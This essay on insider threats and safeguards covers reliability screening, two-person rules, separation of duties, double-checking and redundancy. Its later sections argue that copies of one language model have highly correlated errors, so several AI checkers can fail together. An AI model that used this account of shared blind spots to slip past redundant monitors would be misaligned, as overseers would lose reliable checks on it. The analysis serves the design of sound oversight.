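Several such acts came to light within a year at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. About 5,000 service members worked there, 1,024 of them in the reliability program, and they handled some 1,700 nuclear weapons. Abrams describes four cases, all involving certified people.

In January 1989 Lance Corporal Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, killed himself while on guard in a tower at the weapons facility. For weeks he had talked about suicide, injured himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. He would have been removed if anyone had reported this. In July Tommy Metcalf, a member of the crew responsible for firing a submarine's 24 nuclear missiles, murdered an elderly couple in their home. In August police arrested Commander William Pawlyk, who had held a command at Bangor, after he stabbed a man and a woman to death.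 In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, another missile technician, shot dead two fellow crew members and a pawnshop clerk, and killed himself.

Recent reviews of the men's records had found no grounds for revoking their certification. The navy's later investigation found that people around Drizpaul knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to have been a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. Jelly's behaviour had also been obvious. Better reporting might therefore have led to action in two of the four cases. Abrams mentions no warning sign that anyone could have reported about Metcalf or Pawlyk.

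Abrams chose the Bangor base because of these four cases, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for the program as a whole. They show that certified people could be dangerous, but none of the four men misused a nuclear weapon, so the cases don't show how well two-person control of weapons would have worked.

### Hasan, Mobley and Ivins

Unlike the warnings at Bangor, which stayed with colleagues, those about Major Nidal Hasan reached supervisors and the FBI. Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. According to Bunn and Sagan, he had defended suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues and superiors for years. An FBI-led task force in San Diego also had emails between him and a foreign terrorist, whom the press identified as the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki.

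Each person who might have acted had a reason not to. Removing an officer was slow and laborious, and the army was short of psychiatrists. Some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. Hasan was about to leave the Walter Reed hospital for Fort Hood, so his superiors could get rid of the problem by waiting. The army kept detailed notes on him only locally and destroyed such notes when an officer moved. The evaluations that went with him to each new post were all positive. The task force's Washington office read those evaluations, interviewed nobody, and decided that his emails were for research. The San Diego and Washington offices each thought the other was watching his later messages.

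Sharif Mobley worked as a labourer at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He could move around without an escort except in the most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda, and he allegedly shot a guard while trying to escape. He is not known to have harmed any of the plants, so his case is evidence about reporting rather than sabotage.

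Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, is harder to classify. Investigators concluded that he posted the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and sickened at least 17 others. Bunn and Sagan think he probably did not mean to kill anyone and wanted to revive interest in the threat of anthrax and in his own vaccine work. A supervisor looking for sympathy with terrorists would have found none. The Nautilus Institute paper reports that he repeatedly violated safety rules, probably because of his declining mental and physical health, and eventually lost his access to the anthrax laboratory as a result. But his managers were responding to carelessness, which many scientists show who would never carry out such an attack.

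A duty to report does little if reporting is unpleasant and staying silent carries no penalty. The Nautilus Institute paper summarises a survey of staff at a large energy organisation, which found that the main obstacles were uncertainty about how to interpret a colleague's behaviour and how to respond to it. People were also less likely to step in if the colleague was senior to them or if they doubted that their report would stay confidential. Training and a confidential channel might help with these problems, but they would not have helped much with Hasan, whose superiors understood his behaviour well enough and had easier options than acting on it.

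### How well warning signs predict harm

Cases like these can give the impression that insiders show warning signs before they act. Writers most often cite a figure from the research on computer sabotage in which 92 percent of cases followed a bad event at work. Bunn and Sagan report that in 97 percent of cases, the insider's behaviour had already worried supervisors or colleagues. Well over half of the insiders had a reputation for being disgruntled. The Nautilus Institute paper traces the 97 percent figure to a study of 49 cases.

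As with a failed polygraph, the value of a warning sign depends on how many harmless people also show it. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, ten of whom will commit sabotage, and nearly all ten worry a colleague beforehand. If one in five of the other employees also worries someone at some point, about 2,000 people will be under suspicion. About one in 200 of them will be a saboteur, roughly the same proportion as among people who failed the polygraph in the earlier example. The one-in-five figure is a guess, because the sabotage figures don't include a comparison group of employees who did no harm.

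Hindsight probably inflates the 97 percent as well. Investigators began with a known saboteur and looked for earlier trouble, and colleagues who know about the sabotage may remember an ordinary quarrel as a warning. "Concerning behaviour" is also broad enough to include lateness or a bad temper. Bad events at work are even more common, since disputes and transfers happen to most people at some time. The same applies to life events in general. The Nautilus Institute paper describes a study of American spies in which a life event in the previous six to eight months, sometimes a happy one, had triggered the spying in a third of cases. Bunn and Sagan urge managers to take disgruntlement seriously, but concede that nobody knows how much it raises the chance of a grave act such as stealing nuclear material.

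Signs that are rare among harmless people produce fewer false alarms. If one harmless officer in 5,000 writes to a terrorist preacher, a workforce of 10,000 will contain about two who do. Even if only two of the ten dangerous people also wrote to him, half of the four people flagged would be dangerous. An organisation should be able to investigate four people properly. The failure over Hasan was therefore much worse than failing to notice one unhappy employee among hundreds.

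Weak signs are still useful if the response is mild. A manager who hears that an employee is angry about a demotion can talk to him, settle the grievance or take him off sensitive work for a while, all without believing he is a saboteur. These responses may also help the many people who would never have done any damage. Dismissing everyone who showed such a sign would do far more harm, and might raise p by creating new grievances.

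### What audits have found

The most detailed recent audit is *Nuclear Security* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. It covers the Energy Department, whose sites design and build US nuclear weapons. The department's counterpart to the military scheme is the Human Reliability Program, which continuously evaluates people with access to certain nuclear materials and devices. In 2014 the department added an Insider Threat Program to combine information from security, counterintelligence, personnel and computer staff. This was meant to prevent failures like the one with Hasan, when different offices each had only some of the information about him.

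More than eight years later, the department had still not met seven of the government's 26 minimum standards for such programs. It could not confirm that all cleared staff had taken the required training. It did not monitor all its classified networks and did not know how many stand-alone networks it had. One office directed the program, while another, which reported separately to the Secretary of Energy, analysed the reports and responded to them. Outside reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations since 2015, but the department had no formal system for tracking its responses. NASA, which the department had paid for technical help, ended the arrangement early because so little had changed. The department agreed with the auditors' recommendations and described plans to carry them out.

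The department's last annual report on the program, for 2017, recorded about 250 incidents, about 100 of which the department considered serious. Most were unintentional, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system. Like the military's removal figures, the count includes only what somebody noticed.

GAO measured whether the department had built the required program, not whether the program catches insiders. An agency could meet all 26 standards and still miss an insider like Ivins. There is little direct evidence that these programs work, partly because prevented attacks are hard to count. The Nautilus Institute paper gives one probable example. In 2019 the authorities stopped Christopher Hasson, a Coast Guard lieutenant who was planning mass violence, and the paper credits the insider threat programs that the government ordered in 2011. Managers could learn more by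 testing their own systems, for instance by checking whether staff report a staged warning sign. Bunn and Sagan recommend realistic tests but admit that such tests are very difficult to run, because staff who know about a test behave differently and a test that nobody knows about can put people in danger.

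## Two-person rules and separation of duties

Unlike screening and continuing evaluation, constraint can work even if nobody identifies the unreliable person. One of its oldest forms is the *two-person rule*, which requires at least two authorised people to take part in, or watch, a sensitive act. An insider who can't act alone has to recruit, deceive or overpower a colleague, which should lower q, the chance that an attempt gets past the constraints.

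Businesses used the two-person rule long before it was applied to nuclear missiles. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, traces it to at least 1855, when a British railway company carried gold towards Paris in safes with two locks, each with its own key, and kept the keys off the train. Thieves stole the gold anyway. A railway employee gave them a wax impression of one key, and they found the other in an unlocked cupboard and copied it. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised companies that rented out safe-deposit boxes to open and close their vaults in the presence of two people, and never to keep a key to a rented box. The committee was mainly worried about lawsuits, because a company would find it hard to prove that a clerk had not opened a customer's box if he could have done so alone.

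Modern two-person controls require both people to act, have one act while the other watches, or give each a different part of the task. Each form depends on different qualities in the second person.

### Two people must act

American land-based missiles launch only if two officers each turn a key, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering. Because the machine enforces the rule, neither officer has to watch the other closely or understand everything he does. Either can prevent a launch by not turning his key, as long as nobody forces him to turn it.

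The freedom to refuse mattered in October 1962, when American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. He needed the agreement of the two other senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. If Arkhipov had felt bound to obey his captain, requiring three officers to agree would have provided no protection.

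An officer who is free to refuse an order may refuse a lawful one, or may die before he can carry it out. Engineers can reduce this problem by giving parts of a code to more people than are needed to reconstruct it. Cutting the code in half works badly, because someone who holds three digits of a six-digit code has only a thousand possibilities left to try instead of a million. In 1979 George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a better method, called *secret sharing*.

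Suppose the code is 7, and any two of several ministers should be able to recover it. A computer draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. It gives one minister the point (1, 10), another the point (2, 13), and each of the others a different point on the line. A minister with only one point can't work out the code, because a line can be drawn through that point to any code on the axis. Two points determine the line, and therefore the code. To require three people, the designer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Pedersen describes how ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, uses this method to protect a recovery key for the address system. Experts around the world hold shares of the key, and at least five of them must combine their shares to recover it.

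A two-person rule can also require both people to do the same job separately. Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, whose work Pedersen discusses, built a system in which two administrators separately make the same change to identical copies of a computer system. The change takes effect only if the results match. When the researchers asked users to plant a *back door*, a hidden way into the system, no two users did it in the same way, so the system detected every attempt. This check is stronger than asking a colleague to click "approve", but it takes twice as much labour and the second administrator has to be able to do the whole job.

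### One acts while another watches

Some repairs to a nuclear weapon can't be divided between two technicians, so the US Air Force marks out "no-lone zones", which people may enter only in pairs. Both members of a pair must be certified under the personnel reliability program, be trained and authorised for the task, and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act quickly. Pedersen did not find this last requirement in a navy document from 1979. The addition is important because a clerk might watch a technician sabotage a warhead without realising it.

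A watcher therefore needs competence, attention, and enough independence to stop a colleague or raise the alarm. Differences in rank can weaken that independence. In Pedersen's account of the 1999 EgyptAir crash, which killed more than 200 people, the pilot Gamil el-Batouty ordered a younger officer out of the cockpit before putting the plane into a dive.

Moon, in *Nuclear Security Depends on People*, recalls that when American and Russian officials compared their methods, the Americans described a two-person rule for nuclear warheads and the Russians a three-person rule, in which a supervisor watched two people work. At the transfer points where warheads moved between trains and trucks, the Russians also put bulletproof glass between the trains' security crews and the local guards. Moon, who managed the American side of this cooperation, was puzzled by the glass until his hosts explained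 that it was there to stop the two groups from colluding.

A common objection to two-person rules is the burden they impose. Managers of biological laboratories complain that a second person takes up space and is exposed to the same germs, and some prefer cameras. A camera avoids the danger to the watcher, but somebody still has to monitor the pictures and be close enough to intervene. Elsewhere the rule would cost very little. *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism* (Lyman, 2013) reports that staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the cost of a two-person rule at $165,000 for the three most sensitive plants it regulated. The commission still postponed the rule until the staff had done a full cost-benefit analysis. Lyman, a critic of the nuclear industry, replies that nobody can sensibly put a price on preventing the theft of material for a bomb. Even a rough attempt favours the rule.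 If such a theft would cause $100 billion of damage, lowering its probability by two in a million would justify spending $165,000.

### Each holds a different part

*Separation of duties* means splitting a task so that no single agent controls every step. In a company, one clerk might enter a payment, another approve it, and a third compare the accounts with the bank statement. Casinos have people from unrelated departments count the money together, often with a state official present. Software can enforce a similar division by preventing one user from holding two conflicting roles at once. San Francisco had no such division in 2008, when Terry Childs, the only person with the passwords to the city's computer network, locked everyone else out for weeks.

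Under separation of duties, the second person needs to be competent only in his own part of the work. He doesn't have to watch anybody, because a theft shows up as a mismatch between two sets of records. At Luch, a separate bookkeeper could have noticed that Smirnov's losses were always close to the permitted three percent. But a mismatch usually appears after the material has gone, and somebody has to investigate it. Separation of duties is therefore better suited to protecting money, which a bank can sometimes recover, than to preventing an unauthorized missile launch.

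### Conspiracies and guards

All three forms can fail if the two people conspire. Bunn and Sagan cite a RAND database of insider crimes in which about 10 percent were conspiracies. One honest colleague might have stopped the other 90 percent, but the database covers many kinds of workplace, and conspiracies should make up a larger share of the crimes at places that already have a two-person rule. Suppose a site without the rule would have 90 thefts by lone insiders and 10 by conspirators. If the rule stops 80 percent of the lone thefts and none of the conspiracies, 28 thefts remain, and 36 percent of them are conspiracies. The rule has prevented 72 thefts, but a manager who sees only the remaining crimes may think it useless. Some lone thieves may also respond to the rule by finding a partner.

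Security experts seem to underrate the danger of insiders working together. In a survey of nuclear security specialists that Bunn and Sagan describe, most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none considered a group of insiders one. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at a large Russian nuclear weapons plant tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her. One was a long-standing favourite of hers, and the other had only recently joined her guard.

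Guards are an obvious choice for the second person, but they are insiders too. In the RAND database, they committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. This doesn't show that guards are less honest than other employees, because Bunn and Sagan don't say what share of the staff with access were guards. If it was 41 percent, guards stole at the average rate. The figure does show that posting a guard at a storeroom gives one more person a chance to steal from it. Changing the pairs often might help, since a would-be thief has less time to sound out a partner. Pedersen notes that the IAEA recommends rotation for another reason, that people who always work together become complacent.

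### Threats against both keyholders

The robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast involved no proven conspiracy among its staff. On the night of Sunday 19 December 2004, three men came to the home of Chris Ward, a bank official. Two of them held his family there while the third drove him to the house of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan, in County Down. Another group had already got into that house by posing as police officers, and they took McMullan's wife away. The robbers told both men to go to work as normal the next day. Ward and McMullan, who both had keys to the vault, waited until their colleagues left at six in the evening. Then they let the robbers in, and over about two hours the gang removed £26.5 million. (Ward was the man whom a court later acquitted of taking part willingly.)

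Opening the vault in the 1983 Brink's-Mat raid near Heathrow also took two guards, who held the keys and each knew part of the combination. A colleague working with the gang told them which guards to target. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both men, who gave in, and the gang left with three tons of gold. The single insider could not open the vault himself, but he made the two-person rule much easier to defeat.

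These robberies led researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, to wonder whether sharing control makes coercion easier. In *The Other Insiders*, Applegate (2014) proposed that dividing access among more people makes an organisation safer from insiders but more vulnerable to coercion. One possible reason is that a person who holds only part of a code feels that giving it up matters less. Applegate, an Air Force Academy cadet working at Sandia, planned a survey to test this. It would ask people how they would respond to threats ranging from injury to the death of their families if they held all, half or a fifth of a code.

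The presentation proposes a hypothesis and a research plan but has no results. The effect would have to be fairly large for the hypothesis to hold. If a sole keyholder would give in half the time, and two keyholders decide independently, each would have to give in more than 71 percent of the time for the shared vault to be the easier target (0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5). The gang also has to find and control two people at once, which takes more men and leaves more room for mistakes.

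The Northern Bank case has a simpler explanation. Almost anyone will give in when robbers threaten their family. If each keyholder would do so 95 percent of the time, both would do so about 90 percent of the time, so the second key adds little protection. Secret sharing can make things worse if the organisation hands out many spare shares, because robbers can then target the holders who are easiest to reach. The people who hold ICANN's key shares live in many countries, which makes them much harder to target.

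Banks can also keep one of the two people out of a robber's reach. Pedersen describes a morning opening procedure in which one employee enters the branch alone while another watches from outside. If the first employee doesn't come out and give an agreed signal, the second calls the police. A robber hiding inside can't open the vault, because the second employee isn't there. This would have stopped many ordinary robberies, but probably not the one at the Northern Bank, where the gang had reached both men at home the night before.

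### A second person in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit to use the toilet. His co-pilot was Andreas Lubitz, whom Lufthansa, the owner of Germanwings, had on record as "100 percent fit" to fly. Lubitz locked the door and set the plane to descend from 38,000 feet to 100. The captain had an emergency code for the door, but a pilot inside could override it for five minutes at a time. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the door now kept out the captain, the only person who might have saved the plane. All 150 people on board died when it crashed in the French Alps.

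American airlines already kept two people in the cockpit, calling in a flight attendant when a pilot left. Within days, Canada ordered its airlines to do the same. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended the measure on 27 March without waiting for the investigation, and many European airlines adopted it.

European pilots disliked the two-person cockpit rule. In early 2016 EASA asked for opinions and got 3,784 responses, 86 percent of them from individual pilots. To keep pilots from dominating the results, the agency also analysed a smaller group of 268 respondents, which included all the airlines, national authorities and trade associations that had replied. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reports that 165 of them thought the measure was not effective and appropriate, while 81 thought it was. Respondents feared that it would create new security risks, distract the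 remaining pilot and increase the cabin crew's workload. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union body, also objected that flight attendants might go through less thorough background checks than pilots. Respondents preferred selecting reliable pilots to constraining all of them, and the alternatives they suggested most often were better medical and psychological examinations and peer support.

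That July, EASA changed its advice and left each airline to assess the risks. German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. Their association said the rule did not make flying safer and led to the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door" (Associated Press, 2017). The association counted four other pilot suicides of this kind since 1931, two of them by pilots alone in the cockpit, compared with 1,074 hijackings (The Local, *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash*, 2017).

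This comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers decades when planes had no reinforced doors and doesn't show how many hijackings would result from letting a flight attendant into the cockpit. The door has to open anyway when a pilot goes to the toilet, and the attendant can often enter then. Counts of pilot suicides also differ; Pedersen lists at least eight crashes before Germanwings that pilots appear to have caused deliberately. The concern about giving cabin crew access is more serious, because there are many of them and each would be another insider. But an attendant who wanted to crash the plane would first have to overcome a pilot, while Lubitz was alone in the cockpit.

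On 18 May 2026 EASA changed its position again and restored its recommendation to keep two authorised people in the cockpit. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) points to four incidents since 2012 in which one pilot was alone. It also argues, without giving figures, that experience in the United States, China, Japan and some European airlines has not shown that the rule creates greater risks than it removes. The agency is now mainly concerned with a pilot falling ill while alone, which is more common than murder and doesn't involve an insider trying to defeat the rule. Airlines may still do without the second person if they show their national regulator that other measures are equally safe.

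The new advice defines the second person's role more carefully. A flight attendant can't take over the flying, and EASA says that only qualified flight crew may sit in a pilot's seat. But the attendant can open the door, keep people from interfering with the controls and call for help. Airlines should train attendants for this and normally choose ones with more than a year's experience. The attendant needs only enough competence to recognise an emergency and let the other pilot back in. It is much less certain that an attendant could have stopped Lubitz, since he might have attacked anyone who went near the door. But he would have had to do so in front of a witness, and that alone might have deterred him.

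### How much a second checker adds

Checks in the nuclear world have sometimes failed because the checkers were inattentive. In 2007 an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six live nuclear warheads that the crew thought were dummies. Ground staff hadn't looked through the small windows that would have shown them the difference. Control centre staff hadn't checked the missiles' identification numbers, and the navigator had inspected only the wing with the harmless missiles. In 2001 two Russian officers visiting an American submarine base swapped identity cards to see what would happen, and the guard let both of them in. These cases don't show how often a second check works, because nobody counts the days when nothing goes wrong.

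Hospitals provide better measurements because many require a second nurse to check a dose before a patient gets it, and researchers can compare the dose with the prescription. In 2016 Westbrook and colleagues followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required an *independent* check, in which the second nurse works out the right drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares some of that information beforehand.

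| Hospital policy | Doses | Checked by a second nurse | Errors per 100 doses, checked | Errors per 100 doses, not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check required | 3,563 | 94% | 72 | 71 |
| Check optional | 1,577 | 26% | 29 | 37 |

The error rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except giving a dose at the wrong time. Where the hospital required a check, doing one made no clear difference to the odds of an error. After adjusting for differences among nurses, patients and working conditions, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that checking lowered the odds by 11 percent, but the plausible range ran from a 35 percent reduction to a 21 percent increase, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit. Almost all of the required checks were primed, and only 36 of the 3,563 doses got an independent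 one.

Optional checks seemed to work better, lowering the odds of an error by 29 percent. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for them. Perhaps a nurse who has a specific doubt asks a better question, and her colleague checks more carefully. But the researchers did not assign the checks at random, so the doses that nurses chose to check may have differed from the rest in other ways.

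In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, staff on children's wards said they lacked the time and people for independent checks, and that many seemed pointless for a familiar drug and patient. One said of a dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The rules required two signatures, and the quickest way to get them was a primed check, in which the second checker already knows the first's answer. Checking can also be poor away from busy wards, as in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise where hospital staff typically completed only one of the seven steps in a double-check.

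Some evidence suggests that a second nurse can help under better conditions. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues, 7 of the 21 pairs of nurses told to double-check found the planted errors, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs told to use a single check. The improvement was large, but the experiment was small, and two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found that their quality varied considerably. Surveys can be even harder to interpret. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, Italian units that double-checked only high-risk drugs were much more likely to report frequent errors than units that checked every drug, but units with no double-check were not clearly worse. Differences in how honestly units report their errors could easily produce this pattern.

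The case for independent checks therefore rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence. A nurse who has just heard that a syringe holds the right dose tends to see the right dose, so she repeats her colleague's mistake. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a more recent review, recommends that the second nurse start from the original order, compare it with the prepared dose, and look at the first nurse's check only after finishing her own. AI agents that check one another's work may have the same problem.

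Checking every dose independently would be expensive. The mostly primed checks in Sydney took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes each, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital, and cost about A$2.7 million a year. If an independent check took twice as long, the same hours would cover about 620 doses a day instead of 1,250, and the hospital could reserve these checks for the drugs most likely to kill a child. Westbrook and colleagues called for a large randomised trial to find out whether independent checks are worth the time.

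## Redundancy and shared failure

*Redundancy* is the use of extra people, machines or programs so that work stays safe when one of them fails. It is a constraint, but it lowers q, the chance that a harmful act gets through, only if the extra agents don't all fail together. Any form of redundancy can suffer a *common-mode failure*, in which one shared cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. The second nurse who repeats her colleague's mistake is one example.

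### The chance that two checkers both fail

Suppose two checkers look at every payment, and each misses a fraudulent one with probability p. (Here p describes the checkers, not the people whose payments they check.) If their misses are unrelated, both miss with probability p². If the second checker misses exactly what the first one misses, both miss with probability p. The *error correlation*, written ρ, measures how far the true figure has moved from p² towards p, on a scale from 0 to 1:

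**P(both miss) = p² + ρ(p − p²) = p² + ρp(1 − p)**

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula for the probability that two checkers with different error rates both err as p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the checkers' errors.

If each checker misses one fraud in 100 and the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0, both miss the same fraud one time in 10,000. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same language model. At that value, the chance that both miss is 0.0001 + 0.68 × 0.0099, or about 0.0068, which is one in 146. The second checker then cuts the failure rate by about a third, while an independent one would cut it by 99 percent.

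Small correlations matter too when failures are rare. At ρ = 0.1, the two checkers miss about eleven times as many frauds as independent ones would. A manager who often sees two colleagues disagree may think of them as independent, but a correlation of 0.1 would be very hard to notice in ordinary work.

### What ten judges are worth

With more than two judges, researchers often convert the correlation into an effective number of independent ones. Averaging n independent judgments divides their variance, a measure of random scatter, by n. Correlated errors cancel less well, and the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A panel of n correlated judges therefore has the same scatter as a smaller panel of independent ones:

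**Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

| Error correlation | Ten agents are worth | A hundred agents are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As the number of copies n grows, the effective number of independent copies approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. At a correlation of 0.68, an organisation that goes from ten copies to a hundred gains almost no redundancy.

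The effective number describes how much an average varies, so it can mislead anyone who wants the probability that every checker fails. Ten checkers with p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.68 are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones by this measure, which suggests that all ten miss with a probability of 0.01 to the power 1.4, or about 0.0016. But if the correlation arises because all ten give one shared answer 68 percent of the time and judge separately otherwise, the probability is about 0.0068. That is about four times as high, and almost no lower than with two checkers. Other patterns with the same pairwise correlation would give different results, so finding out how a large panel fails requires measuring the whole panel and not only its pairs.

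### The Byzantine generals

These formulas assume that a faulty checker only makes mistakes. A faulty participant may also lie, and may tell different lies to different colleagues. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many honest participants are needed to cope with this. In the problem, generals surround an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the plan he ordered.

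Three generals cannot do this if one may be a traitor. In an example from a lecture at Imperial College London, the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Always obeying the commander works if Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, but if the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

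Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each still have two true versions and one false one. If the commander sends two orders to attack and one to retreat, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and all attack. In general, agreement despite f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 participants. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because a lieutenant can then prove that the commander gave contradictory orders.

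The result holds however the faulty participants behave, even if they conspire. But it assumes that no more than f participants are faulty, and a shared cause can make more than f fail at once.

A system of seven computers can tolerate two faulty ones. If each independently has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, the chance that three or more are faulty is about one in 29,000. If all seven run the same program, and there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker knows how to take it over, the chance rises to one in 100. Running different software on three of the machines doesn't restore the guarantee, because a single flaw would still corrupt the other four, and tolerating four faulty machines takes 13 in total. These failures don't contradict the theorem, which covers a system of seven only when at most two are faulty.

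The guarantee is also only that the loyal generals will agree, not that their decision will be right. If seven loyal generals all misread the same map, they can still agree on a disastrous attack.

### Programs written by separate teams

An obvious remedy is to make the participants different. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to do this with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. The method could be very reliable if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

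Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a carefully tested reference program.

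Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that if programs with these failure rates had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One version from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from the University of California failed on all of them. If the two had been independent, they would probably have shared no failures.

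The students made the same mistakes because they found the same things hard. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but can give different results when a computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Even the programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the shared mistakes.

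Knight and Leveson drew only a limited conclusion from their test of one small problem. They thought voting might still reach a required level of reliability if engineers used more versions and allowed for shared failures. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that these critics misdescribed it.

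Other programs might fail together less often, but this is hard to prove. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. To check that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, an engineer would have to run them for well over 100,000 years.

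*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. It used 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Like the students, the agents had trouble with geometry. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by several companies' agents.

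Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program that failed 10,469 times. Voting was far less effective against faults that programs shared. Nearly a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, up to 419 times each, probably because two of the three programs usually had the same fault and outvoted the correct one. An engineer would still be better off with three such programs than with one picked at random, but multiplying their failure rates together would greatly underestimate how often the group fails.

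### Sagan's case against more guards

A person may make less effort when there is a backup, while a program runs the same way with or without one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

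The first is common-mode failure. An added part can fail in a way that brings down the whole system. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* recounts two of Sagan's examples. Extra engines protect an aircraft against engine failure, but each one might explode and bring the plane down. Extra bodyguards protect a politician, but any of them might be an assassin, as two of Indira Gandhi's were. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of being an infiltrator, the chance of having at least one is about 5 percent with five guards and 18 percent with 20.

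The second reason is shirking. A guard who believes a colleague will notice an intruder may pay less attention himself. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take bigger risks. A manager who has doubled the number of guards might agree to store more plutonium at the site.

Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He accepted that guards affect one another's performance but showed that Sagan's figures on shirking depended heavily on one assumption. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards. Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops an attack under each assumption.

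| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition reduces effectiveness by 15 percent | Each addition reduces effectiveness by 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

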